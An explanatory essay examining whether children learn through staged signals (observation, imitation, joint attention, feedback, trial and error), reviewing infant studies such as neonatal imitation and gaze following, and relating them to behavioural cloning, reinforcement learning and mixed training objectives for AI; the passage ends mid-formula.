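# How children learn from imitation, shared attention, feedback and trial and error, and whether this justifies combining learning signals in AI

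## The claim that children learn in stages, and the learning signals it names

Children learn by copying people, looking where others are looking, responding to praise and disapproval, and trying things out. Machine learning has a rough counterpart to each of these, but engineers have mostly developed them as separate methods. Some researchers think a machine would learn better if it had them all. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, traces developmental robotics, the design of robots on principles taken from child development, back to that suggestion.

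A more specific version of the claim describes the order in which children begin to use these kinds of information. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) write that children at first learn largely by imitation and observation. They then gradually develop joint attention with adults by following the adults' gaze. Later they begin to adjust their behaviour to other people's judgements and preferences, and once they can reason abstractly about how a task fits together, they can imitate its goals as well as its movements. Children also learn by trial and error throughout. From this, Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be possible to build one learner that accepts many types of human guidance.

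This account is one paragraph near the end of a long survey, and perhaps Zhang and colleagues didn't intend it as a major claim. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a shorter survey from two years earlier, has a corresponding paragraph that places imitation early in life and reinforcement late. It gives no childhood sequence, and says only that an animal probably uses every intermediate signal it can. For the sequence in the later version, Zhang and colleagues cite Albert Bandura's doll experiments, in which preschool children copied an adult's aggression, a 2008 work by Goswami on gaze following, and B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on reinforcement. They cite nothing for the age at which feedback starts to matter, or for the claim that goal imitation develops late.

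### What each signal gives the learner

A learning signal is the information that determines how a learner changes. The signals in the staged account contain different information but are easy to confuse.

Imitation is reproducing another person's actions, including the way they were done. A girl watches her father open a medicine bottle by pressing the cap down with his palm while turning it, and she does the same. She learns from him which action to take. If she had noticed only that the bottle comes open, and had tried to open it with her teeth, psychologists would call it emulation, which means reaching the same result by any means. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* describes emulation as goal-oriented learning and imitation as process-oriented learning. If her father absent-mindedly taps the bottle on the table before opening it, and she copies the tap too, that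 is overimitation, which means copying actions that visibly do nothing towards the goal.

Observational learning is broader than any of these. By watching, the girl may learn only which cupboard the medicine is in, without copying anything. The first stage of the staged account, "imitation and observation", covers both copying and learning of this kind, so evidence that babies learn by watching is not by itself evidence that they copy.

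Joint attention is two people attending to the same thing in a coordinated way. When a grandmother turns towards a dog across the street and the baby turns too, the baby can connect the word "dog" with the animal. The baby learns which object matters, but not what to do with it. Gaze following, or looking where another person is looking, is only one way to reach joint attention. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, tracked the eyes of one-year-olds and their parents as they played with toys and found evidence that hands provide another route, since people tend to look at what they are handling.

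Researchers also disagree about how much coordination joint attention requires. Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention*, describe a split between those who accept coordinated attention to one object and those who also require a sign that each person knows the other is attending, such as a glance at the partner's face. In their own study, they required at least three seconds of shared focus and an overt sign of this kind. A looser definition will tend to put the start of joint attention earlier, so the age assigned to this "stage" depends partly on how researchers code the behavior.

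For machines, the closest equivalent to joint attention is usually a recording from an eye tracker, which researchers convert into a map of how likely a person is to look at each part of an image. Zhang and colleagues describe programs that learn to predict this map and then use it to help choose an action. This seems closer to gaze following than to joint attention, since nobody checks where the machine is looking.

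Evaluative feedback is another person's judgement of what the learner did. If a boy writes his name and his teacher says "Lovely", he learns how good the attempt was. If she frowned, he would have to work out for himself what to change. A machine receives this feedback as a number, which might be positive when it jumps over a skull in a video game and negative when it runs into one. A person can also give feedback as a preference, by watching two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picking the better one. Both signals are attractive because judging is often easier than doing. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach who could not perform at the athlete's level. Feedback is more complicated for people because praise is pleasant as well as informative. *The influence of social feedback on reward learning* therefore separates social feedback that is itself a reward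 or punishment from feedback that supports learning from something else in the environment.

In goal imitation, which the 2021 survey calls hierarchical imitation, the learner copies the plan of a task and works out the details. A child who has watched her parents lay the table knows that plates, forks and glasses have to end up on it, and fetches them in her own way. The learning signal is the set of results to aim for. With a machine, a trainer names a subgoal, such as reaching the foot of a ladder, and the program finds the moves. Goal imitation overlaps considerably with emulation.

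In trial and error, a learner acts, sees what happens, and adjusts later actions. The information comes from the result of the action, so no second person is needed. For example, a toddler puts a large block on a small one, sees the tower fall, and puts the large block underneath next time.

### Two objectives for a machine

Engineers express most of this as one of two formulas. Both concern a policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action, usually implemented as a neural network.

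Behavioural cloning is the plainest machine version of imitation. An engineer collects $N$ recorded situations, each with the action the demonstrator took in it, and adjusts the policy to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th recorded situation, $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action in it, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the network gives to that action. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so training concentrates on actions to which the network gives low probability. A small drone learned to fly down a forest trail by training this way on a hiker's camera footage and a record of which way the hiker walked.

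The same formula applies to supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a language model to reproduce chosen example answers. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the answer so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

The formula does not account for what happened after the action or whether the action was good. It also covers only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A drone that drifts off the trail sees pictures unlike any of the hiker's, makes a worse choice, and drifts further, which researchers call compounding error. It is less clear than it used to be how much this must hurt performance. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound for learning with the logarithmic loss above when the demonstrator's policy is one the learner could adopt.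 With high probability, a standard measure of the distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's falls at least as fast as one over the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear separately in the bound.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the machine version of trial and error. The engineer wants the following quantity to be as large as possible, here in the form that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, use:

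$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

At time step $t$, the policy $\pi$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the reward is a single number, $r(s_t, a_t)$. The last step is $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over the runs this policy would produce, which vary by chance in both the policy's choices and the world's responses.

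The important difference is that cloning averages over situations in someone else's record, whereas RL averages over situations that the learner's own behaviour brought about, which researchers call "on-policy" learning. An RL learner therefore meets the consequences of its own mistakes, but it has to make those mistakes first. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that this usually takes thousands or millions of steps.

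Ratings and preferences mostly enter through $r$, either directly or through a second network that learns to predict which behaviour people would prefer. Demonstrations can also enter through $r$. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program tries to infer what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning why an expert acts, whereas cloning learns how. Gaze does not fit either formula very naturally, because it does not specify an action or a score. Engineers supply it as an extra input, use it to mask the parts of the image that people ignore, or add gaze prediction as a side task during training.

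### Three claims that could come apart

The staged account contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the stages occur in this order, that the order helps the child, and that the same order would help a machine.

The order of the stages depends on the ages at which children reach them, and the works that Zhang and colleagues cite do not settle it. The Bandura experiments they cite as evidence for early imitation tested preschool children. Joint attention typically emerges at around nine or ten months, so these children had presumably been sharing attention with adults for years. Joint attention also doesn't look much like a stage that a child passes through. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues filmed 14 Swedish parent-child pairs at play and found that joint attention rose steadily from nine months, taking up 76% of the time by age three.

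Dupoux and colleagues hold instead that learning from observation and learning from action are both "active from birth". Their example is a toddler with a new toy, who may explore it at random, copy a playmate's goal or gesture depending on context, or follow a parent's instructions. If toddlers can already copy goals, it is hard to see why goal imitation should come last. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further and denies that children start by imitating at all. These objections might not rule out the weaker claim that the signals overlap from early on and their relative importance shifts with age.

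*Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* gives the usual case for imitation, that copying is faster than waiting for carers to shape one's behaviour with rewards and safer than finding things out alone. This argument applies at any age, so it does not show that imitation should come before the other signals. Babies can do little to the world around them, so they might spend early life mostly watching whether or not that is the best way to begin.

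Showing that the order helps would require comparing children who received the signals in different orders, which is practical only for small tasks. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes one such comparison. Some children played freely with a toy before any social interaction, while a tutor showed others what to do and then left them alone with it. Playing first allowed children to build their own motivations, which a tutor could later work with. If anything, this favours exploring before copying, but it concerns a single toy and is weak evidence about the course of childhood.

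The order in which children learn may not matter for training machines. In a game with very rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a policy that starts at random can go a long time without finding a reward. Cloning gives it a reasonable starting point, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that engineers often use it as a first step for that reason. Starting with cloning would make sense even if children learned in the opposite order. And even if children follow the sequence exactly, that might be only because their eyes, muscles and memory mature slowly, and a program need not share those limits.

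The staged account could be mistaken for a related idea, curriculum learning, in which a machine trains on easier material before harder. Nguyen links it to the developmental stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget. This approach orders material by difficulty and could use a single learning signal throughout.

### One after another, together, or by choice

Building the unified learner that Zhang and colleagues hope for requires deciding how to combine the learning signals, and there are at least three quite different ways to do so. The signals don't have to be introduced in any particular order.

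Engineers can apply learning signals one after another, as they normally do with large language models. These models first learn to predict text (pretraining), then to copy chosen answers (fine-tuning), and then undergo RL. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes fine-tuning followed by RL as the standard pipeline. This arrangement looks most like the staged account, but Dupoux and colleagues treat it as a prime example of how machines differ from children, because human experts fix the recipe in advance and the phases stay disconnected.

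Or the signals can act together in one objective. *AMFT* (2025) has a simple form of this:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is a loss that falls as expected reward rises, $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the imitation loss, and $\mu$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the model trains only on imitation, and at 0 it trains only on reward. Training in sequence is the special case in which $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. Yu and colleagues review many ways of setting $\mu$, including fixed schedules and adjustments based on how often the model answers correctly. They also describe methods that choose one signal for each problem, using imitation for problems the model fails and RL for those it can solve.

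Mixing learning signals can have drawbacks. *TSRL* (2026) reports that when agents learned one kind of task after another, adding a fixed share of imitation loss to the RL loss helped with the new task. But these agents lost substantially more of an earlier skill, shopping on a simulated website, than agents that received imitation only when a trigger activated it.

Finally, the learner can choose from moment to moment how to learn. Nguyen built robot learners that decide whether to practise alone or ask for a demonstration, which task to work on, and which tutor to ask, based on which choice has been producing the most progress. These learners needed fewer demonstrations and coped better with poor tutors. Some of the methods with a dial also adjust themselves, but the dial changes how much a given piece of data counts, while the robot's choice determines what data it gets next.

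Dupoux and colleagues want a general version of this, a controller that switches between observing and acting in response to cues such as uncertainty or prediction error. They acknowledge that they have only a blueprint. They model the controller on children, citing work in which children who recognise that they do not know enough start to explore or ask for help.

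## What newborns and young infants learn from first

The staged account puts imitation at the start of childhood. This is hard to test in newborns because they can do little on purpose. They see poorly and can't reach for things, but they are good at sucking, so much of the earliest evidence about what babies learn from comes from pacifiers wired to record sucking.

### Sucking to hear a voice

In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten babies, all less than three days old, a nipple connected to recording equipment. How long a baby paused between bursts of sucking determined whether it heard its own mother or another baby's mother reading the same Dr. Seuss story. Eight of the ten changed the length of their pauses in the direction that produced their own mother's voice, according to Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice*.

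These babies seem to have learned in two ways. They recognised their mothers' voices although they had spent at most 12 hours with them since birth, so they had probably learned the voices in the womb. In a later experiment, mothers read a rhyme aloud during pregnancy, and their newborns sucked more to hear that rhyme than a new one, even in a stranger's voice. Silvestri and colleagues (2025) mention a similar finding with melodies, which slowed the heart rate of newborns who had heard them before birth. Learning by listening in this way is close to observational learning, but it involves no copying.

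The babies also changed what they did to get the voice, which looks like trial and error. But perhaps pleasant sounds excite babies, and excited babies suck differently. *High-amplitude sucking and newborns* (Floccia, Christophe and Bertoncini, 1997) reports three experiments on whether newborns learn the link between sucking and sound. In the first, newborns whose sucking switched on speech sounds sucked no more than newborns who heard nothing, although two-month-olds in earlier work had done so. In the second, the experimenters changed the sounds partway through. Sucking then increased among babies who controlled the sounds, but not among babies who heard sounds regardless of what they did. The third experiment found that variety in the sounds was itself a reward. Floccia and colleagues concluded that newborns do learn the link. The second experiment seems to be the best evidence, since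 both groups heard speech but only one could control it.

The effect doesn't always appear, though. Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen*, let 36 newborns suck to hear a recording of a single word, "baby". They averaged 28.7 sucks a minute when the word came in their mother's voice and 27.0 when it came in a stranger's, a difference that could easily be chance. Brain recordings in other studies suggest that newborns can tell their mother's voice from this one word, so Moon and colleagues think the babies recognised the voice but didn't find it worth working for. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any failure to find an effect. Another 29 babies dropped out of the analysis, a normal rate for such experiments, mostly because they were drowsy. Still, 35 years of sucking studies have mostly found that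 newborns will suck to hear a sound they know and like.

### Kicking to move a toy

The evidence is much stronger for three-month-olds, and comes mainly from the mobile task, which researchers have used since the late 1960s. A baby lies on its back under a hanging toy, and an experimenter counts its kicks for a few minutes while the toy hangs still. The experimenter then ties a ribbon from the baby's ankle to the toy, so that kicking moves it and harder kicks move it more. Finally, the experimenter disconnects the ribbon and keeps counting. By convention, researchers say a baby has learned if, by the end of the connected period, it kicks at least 1.5 times as often as it did at the start. In North American samples, 80–90% of three-month-olds meet this criterion within one session, and they still remember the link days later.

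The traditional explanation is that babies enjoy seeing the toy move, and the enjoyment reinforces kicking. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) argue that this explanation is incomplete. They used motion-capture cameras to track the toy and the feet of 16 babies aged three to four months. They also added a phase in which the experimenter moved the toy and the baby could not. In this phase, the babies tended to freeze and watch, and their foot movement fell by 34%. Once connected to the toy by a ribbon, they gradually became more active, peaking at about 10 metres of foot movement a minute, compared with about 6 when the experimenter controlled the toy. They kept this up after the experimenter detached the ribbon, as though trying to get the toy going again.

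The freezing is evidence against the idea that a moving toy simply stimulates kicking. It is weaker evidence against strict reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens only the action that produces it, because kicking produced nothing in that phase. The kicking after disconnection is also ambiguous, because learners often persist for a while after a reward stops, and this phase lasted only about a minute and a half on average.

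The rhythm of the connected phase gives Sloan and colleagues better evidence. Babies typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for two or more. The pauses are informative because a baby who kicked without stopping could never tell whether the toy would have moved anyway. Some babies' activity also changed abruptly. One boy doubled his activity within a minute, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as the moment he discovered that he was making the toy move. A girl who would also have passed the conventional test was still slowly speeding up after six minutes. The sample is small, and the most detailed analysis concerns the boy, so sudden discovery may be only one of several ways babies learn this.

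Both interpretations describe trial and error, but they differ on what the babies were trying to achieve. An engineer building a learner like this would have to decide whether to reward it for the toy's movement or for finding out what it controls.

This kind of learning doesn't seem to require months of practice at moving. In Tajikistan, most families keep babies in a *gahvora*, a cradle that binds the limbs and torso, for 18 to 22 hours a day at three months. Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026), in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, gave the mobile task to 26 of these babies at home. As a group, they came to kick more with the connected leg than with the free one, so they were not just becoming more active after hours of confinement. When kicking no longer moved the mobile, they fussed and cried much more.

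Karasik and colleagues say that all the infants learned, but this is true only of the group averages. Only 14 of the 26 infants reached the conventional threshold of a 1.5-fold increase in kicking, well below the North American rate. The gap is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group of unrestricted babies and the threshold depends heavily on how much a baby kicks to begin with. Babies just out of the cradle kicked less at first, which made the threshold easier to reach, and 9 of 13 reached it, compared with 5 of the 13 who had been free for longer. The safer conclusion is that severe restriction doesn't prevent this learning, though it is unclear whether it makes the learning slower or less common.

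### Whether newborns imitate

For decades, most psychologists believed that newborns imitate. If they did, the evidence above would be only a minor problem for the staged account. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies 12 to 21 days old stuck out their tongues after seeing an adult do it, and opened their mouths after seeing an adult do that. In a handbook chapter, Meltzoff and Williamson describe later work with newborns as young as 42 minutes and count more than two dozen replications.

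The finding attracted so much attention because a newborn has never seen its own face. To copy a protruding tongue, it has to match a movement it sees to one it can only feel. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. If babies can solve it within an hour of birth, at least part of the solution must be innate.

The main rival explanation is that babies stick out their tongues when something interests them, so a baby who does it after watching an adult do the same is showing interest rather than imitating. *The development of imitation in infancy* (Jones, 2009) describes experiments in which young babies stuck out their tongues in response to flashing lights, dangling toys and the overture to *The Barber of Seville*. Jones also followed two boys week by week, and each stopped sticking out his tongue at toys in the same week that he first managed to grab one.

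Meltzoff has replied that general excitement should increase all sorts of movements, whereas babies produce the particular gesture they have just seen. Jones answers that excitement specifically makes young babies stick out their tongues, and that there is little good evidence that they match any other gesture. An earlier review of 35 studies found that newborns reliably matched only tongue protrusion. If that is right, Meltzoff's argument is much weaker, because it needs the same babies to match at least two gestures.

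Telling these explanations apart takes many comparisons. A baby who sticks out its tongue more often when it sees a protruding tongue than when it sees an open mouth might be imitating, or might just find tongues more exciting. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) showed babies 11 different displays at one, three, six and nine weeks. Nine were gestures, such as a happy face, a pointing finger and an "mmm" sound, and two were objects that moved a little like a mouth or tongue. Of the 106 babies they recruited, 64 stayed awake and calm enough to be included in the analysis across all four ages.

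Oostenbroek and colleagues reproduced the traditional result when they used only the traditional comparison: at one week and at nine weeks, babies stuck out their tongues more at a protruding tongue than at an open mouth. But the difference disappeared when they used a happy face as the comparison. The study tested nine gestures at four ages, which gave 36 chances to find imitation. In 14 of these, babies produced the gesture more after seeing it than after seeing at least one other display, but there was no case in which they produced it more than after every other display.

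Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) obtained the raw data and disagreed. *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* lists 11 design flaws that they think made imitation harder to detect, and reports significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. The two analyses partly agree. When Oostenbroek and colleagues pooled the four ages, they also found more tongue protrusion in response to a tongue than to seven of the ten other displays, the exceptions being the open mouth, the happy face and the sad face. So there is probably an effect to explain, and the dispute is largely about which comparisons must show a difference before the behaviour counts as imitation. The stricter standard seems more reasonable here, because excitement is a serious alternative explanation and some faces may be as exciting as a tongue.

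A larger body of data has not settled the matter. *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results from 33 groups of babies up to six weeks old. The average effect was $d = 0.68$ (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), which is fairly large for psychology. Here $d$ is the difference between how often babies produced a gesture after seeing it and how often they produced it otherwise, divided by the standard deviation. But the results varied widely between studies. Davis and colleagues tested 13 features of method that earlier reviewers had blamed for failures, including how long the adult performed the gesture and how the baby was sitting. None of these explained the variation, but which research group ran the study did. Six of the 16 research groups consistently found imitation and the others did not. Small, imprecise studies also tended to report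 large positive effects, with few matching negative ones, as one would expect if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

Davis and colleagues offer two explanations. Newborn imitation may be real but depend on some unidentified detail of procedure that the successful laboratories share. Or it may not exist, and the average may come from researchers' freedom to choose what to count and when to stop. All seven had also worked on the 2016 study, which supplied 225 of the 336 results, so they were hardly neutral, but leaving that study out did not significantly change the average. Many papers also leave out relevant details, which weakens the finding that none of the 13 features explained anything. More than half, for example, omit whether the baby had already seen the experimenter's face, which Meltzoff considers important.

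Even if newborns can imitate, the ability may not be much use to them. An ability that appears only under conditions nobody can specify is unlikely to be a baby's main way of learning at home. Babies also stick out their tongues and open their mouths without a demonstration, so they learn no new action by matching these gestures. The staged account depends on newborns learning by imitating, which is a stronger claim than either side of this dispute has tested.

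### When copying appears

Evidence from older babies is easier to interpret. For *Imitation in Infancy* (2007), Jones asked the parents of 162 babies aged 6 to 20 months to perform four of eight simple actions, each for up to three minutes, and encourage their babies to join in. She counted an action as imitated at a given age only if significantly more babies produced it while watching it than while watching something else. By this test, six-month-olds did not imitate any of the actions. Saying "aaah" was the only action to pass before 12 months, and the other seven passed between 12 and 18 months. Tongue protrusion, which newborns have been said to imitate, passed at 18 months.

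Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest an earlier start, at six to eight months. They cite an experiment in which an adult took a mitten off a puppet, shook it to ring a bell inside and put it back on. Six-month-olds repeated part of this a day later. Jones doubts that they were imitating, since three-quarters of them only pulled the mitten off. They may have learned that the mitten comes off, which would be emulation. In another experiment she describes, an adult dropped a ball in front of children aged 7 to 27 months. Most tried to recreate the bounce by moving the ball up and down by hand instead of dropping it.

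This fits poorly with the staged account, in which goal imitation comes last, because these children seem to have reproduced results before they reliably reproduced actions. However, pulling off a mitten is much simpler than copying the plan of a complicated task, so more complex goal imitation could still come late.

Infants may also copy others too faintly for a parent to see. In *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy*, de Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate (2018) recorded electrical activity in the muscles of four-month-olds as they watched other people's actions. Babies whose mothers copied their facial expressions more showed more facial mimicry themselves. This automatic response might be a forerunner of imitation, but it isn't yet a way of learning a new skill, such as opening a bottle.

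### Learning to imitate by being imitated

The link that de Klerk and colleagues found suggests how babies could solve the correspondence problem without innate knowledge. A baby opens its mouth and feels itself doing so. Its mother opens hers in reply, and the baby sees what an opening mouth looks like. After enough repetitions, the baby associates the sight with the movement, and eventually the sight alone can prompt the movement. Babies have plenty of opportunity for this. In recordings that Jones reviews, parents copied the sounds of their two- to six-month-old babies two or three times every ten minutes. The babies matched their parents about once every 20 to 30 minutes, probably by chance.

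*Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated* (Essler, Becher and colleagues, 2023) followed mothers and babies from 6 to 18 months. Babies whose mothers imitated them more at 14 months imitated better at 18 months. Babies whose mothers responded more sensitively to them at 6 months also tended to imitate better at 18 months, and the mothers' imitation at 14 months statistically accounted for at least some of this connection.

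*Origin of cultural learning* (2023), LMU Munich's account of the study, summarizes the finding as "babies imitate because they are imitated", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Following the same families over time shows which came first, so a child's skill at 18 months can't have caused what its mother did at 14 months. But mothers chose how much to imitate, and those who did it often probably differed in other ways, such as how much they played with their children or what genes they passed on. Some children can already copy a little at 14 months, and their copying may lead their mothers to copy them more. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The step from sensitivity to imitation has the same weakness, because nobody assigned either one at random.

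An experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants* (Somogyi and Esseily, 2014), an adult copied some babies during play, while others played with an adult who didn't copy them or played alone. When an adult then demonstrated how to fetch a toy with a rake, the babies she had copied learned best. This is good evidence that being copied helps a baby learn from a demonstration soon afterwards, though the benefit could come from paying more attention to the adult or liking her more. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* (Sauciuc, Zlakowska and colleagues, 2020) found that six-month-olds notice when an adult copies them, and look and smile more at her. The rake experiment doesn't show that being copied builds the ability to imitate over months. A more direct test would have some parents copy one gesture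 for several months and others a different one, and then check which gestures each group of babies could imitate.

### The order of the earliest signals

Comparing ages across these experiments is slightly biased against imitation. Young babies suck and kick all day, so learning is easy to detect in those movements, whereas a baby can't copy a finger movement until it can control its fingers. But limited motor control can't fully explain why imitation appears late, because newborns can easily stick out their tongues. And in an experiment that Jones reviews, researchers taught one- and two-year-olds to perform four gestures on cue, but the children still didn't copy an adult who performed them.

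There is strong evidence that three-month-olds learn from the results of their own actions, and fairly strong evidence that newborns can when the result is appealing enough. Before birth, babies also learn to recognize sounds just by hearing them. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to be right that children learn at first by observation, if listening counts, but are probably wrong to include imitation. Their claim that children learn by trial and error throughout is well supported.

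Imitation may not even come before joint attention, which typically emerges at nine or ten months. Babies in Jones's 2007 experiment began imitating most of the actions after that age, which would reverse the first two stages. This reversal is much less certain, because the ages come from different babies in different studies, and the starting age for imitation could be anywhere from 4 to 18 months depending on what researchers count as imitation.

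It is also still unclear whether newborns imitate at all. Davis and colleagues propose that several laboratories with no stake in the answer jointly run one large study, with the analysis fixed in advance. A clear positive result would show that imitation is one of the earliest things babies do, but not that it comes before trial and error, because babies a day or two old already adjust their sucking to hear a sound they like.

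## How infants, and a robot, learn to look where others look

In the staged account, children first imitate and then develop joint attention by following adults' gaze. *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following* (Astor, Lindskog and colleagues, 2020) reports that babies begin to follow gaze at about three months and do so more from about six. That is earlier than most of the imitation Jones observed. Psychologists disagree about why babies follow a look. Babies may already sense that the adult wants to show them something, or they may have learned that there is often something interesting where adults look.

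### Two explanations of gaze following

Some psychologists think babies are born with a sensitivity to other people's intentions. According to the best-known version of this view, natural pedagogy, babies expect to be taught and take signals such as eye contact or baby talk as a sign that a lesson is coming. Newborns find an object on a screen faster if a face has just moved its eyes towards it. In a 2008 experiment, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after she had made eye contact or used baby talk, but not after an animation had drawn their attention to her face. Other researchers later found the same pattern in Vanuatu, where parents and babies spend less time face to face.

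None of this evidence is very strong. Newborns respond this way only if they see the eyes move, so they may just be tracking motion. Six-month-olds have also followed an adult's gaze after she shivered, which communicates nothing in particular, and in a larger study they followed an adult's gaze without any signal at all.

Other psychologists think babies learn to follow gaze by trial and error. For example, a father glances at a cat coming through the door, and his daughter happens to turn the same way and sees it. After this happens enough times, she follows his gaze more often. She can learn that his gaze predicts where she'll see something interesting without knowing that he has a mind. Newborns who change how they suck to hear a voice may be learning in a similar way.

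Researchers can't easily choose between these explanations by experiment. Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* that a baby who learned to follow gaze through rewards might also understand intentions. Evidence of such learning can therefore show only that babies don't need to understand intentions to follow gaze. A more useful test would look for something that only one of the explanations predicts, and work with a robot produced a candidate.

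### A robot that learned sideways first

Yukie Nagai and colleagues built a robot with a camera and a movable head. At the start of each training trial, the robot pointed its camera at an experimenter's face. She held up an object and looked at it. The robot's software blurred the camera image to imitate a baby's eyesight and fed it to a small neural network, which then turned the robot's head by sending a command to the joints in its head and neck.

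If the object was in the centre of the robot's new view, the network stayed as it was. If the object was off to one side or out of sight, the program added random noise to the network's connections. Settings that led to good turns therefore tended to stay, while the program kept changing the others at random. The robot eventually learned to turn towards whatever the experimenter was looking at, even with images it had not seen in training.

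The robot learned by trial and error, using only whether the object ended up in the middle of its view. Silverstein and colleagues call this social reinforcement, but the experimenter didn't praise or correct the robot.

The robot learned to follow looks to the left and right before looks up and down. Images of the experimenter's face varied more when she looked from side to side, which gave the network more to learn from. If babies learn in a similar way, they should also follow horizontal looks first. There is no obvious reason to expect this order if babies follow gaze because they understand that adults communicate.

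### Whether babies do the same

Silverstein and colleagues tested this on babies aged 6, 12 and 18 months. Each baby sat in front of a screen showing a photograph of a woman's face, with copies of the same object to the left, to the right, above and below. The woman looked straight ahead for one second, and then her eyes switched to one of the objects for two seconds. An eye tracker measured how much of the time a baby spent looking at any of the objects went to the one she was looking at:

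| Age | Number of babies | Share of looking when her eyes turned left or right | Share when her eyes turned up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 12 months | 40 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 18 months | 20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In other trials there was no face, and a single object appeared in one of the four places. Babies of all ages easily found it in all four, so they had no trouble moving their eyes up and down. Silverstein and colleagues concluded that six-month-olds could not yet follow gaze, and that the older babies could follow it only horizontally.

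The paper gives the chance level as 0.5, but a baby choosing among four objects at random would score 0.25, and the reported $t$ values for the two older groups fit 0.25. Neither figure reproduces the reported tests for the six-month-olds. Their average for horizontal looks is also almost the same as the older babies', yet the paper treats only the older babies' average as better than chance. The six-month results seem to contain an error, which makes them poor evidence that the youngest babies couldn't follow gaze.

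A more serious problem is that babies might prefer to look sideways. A baby that ignored the woman's eyes and spent a third of its time on each side object and a sixth on each of the other two would score 0.33 when she looked left or right and 0.17 when she looked up or down. The 12- and 18-month-olds scored almost exactly this. A baby that ignores the eyes must average 0.25 across the four directions, whichever ones it prefers, and these two groups averaged about 0.26. The trials without a face don't rule this out, because they showed only one object and babies had no other object to look at instead.

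Silverstein and colleagues suggest that a habit of looking sideways might explain why the older babies scored below chance on vertical looks. They also mention a pilot study in which 12-month-olds followed gaze with these pictures. A better check would be to see whether babies look at the left-hand object more when the woman looks left than when she looks right. This should be easy because the data are public.

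Even without these problems, the experiment would support only half of the prediction. The robot eventually learned to follow vertical looks, but the 18-month-olds did not, so the experiment did not show the second stage in infants. The task may have been too hard, since only the eyes moved and babies respond best when the head turns too.

### Stages without a change of signal

The robot is informative even if babies turn out not to resemble it. It learned to follow sideways looks before vertical ones because of what it saw, while using the same rule and the same learning signal throughout. Similarly, someone who learns a language from films picks up common words before rare ones without changing how she learns. Someone watching the robot train might have mistaken the second stage for a new ability switching on.

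The order in which children acquire skills is therefore weak evidence that they have moved from one learning signal to another. Gaze following might appear at around six months because babies develop a new sensitivity to intentions, or because it takes about six months of trial and error around adults who look at things. The staged account does not distinguish between these explanations. Someone building a machine might have to design the new sensitivity under the first explanation, but might only need to provide a suitable environment and enough time to learn under the second.

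This doesn't show that children never gain a new signal. The robot's two stages belong to a single skill, and claiming that imitation, joint attention and sensitivity to praise all come from one rule is a much bigger step. A skill learned by trial and error can also give a child a new source of information, as gaze following does when it helps a baby learn words.

### What the reward might be

If babies learn to follow gaze because it pays off, it matters what the payoff is. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, simulated a baby facing an adult and two objects. On each trial, the baby either follows the adult's gaze or looks at one of the objects at random. It keeps an estimate of how valuable each option is, starting at zero, and updates it with a simple form of Q-learning, a standard RL method:

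$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha\,(R\,p - Q_t)$$

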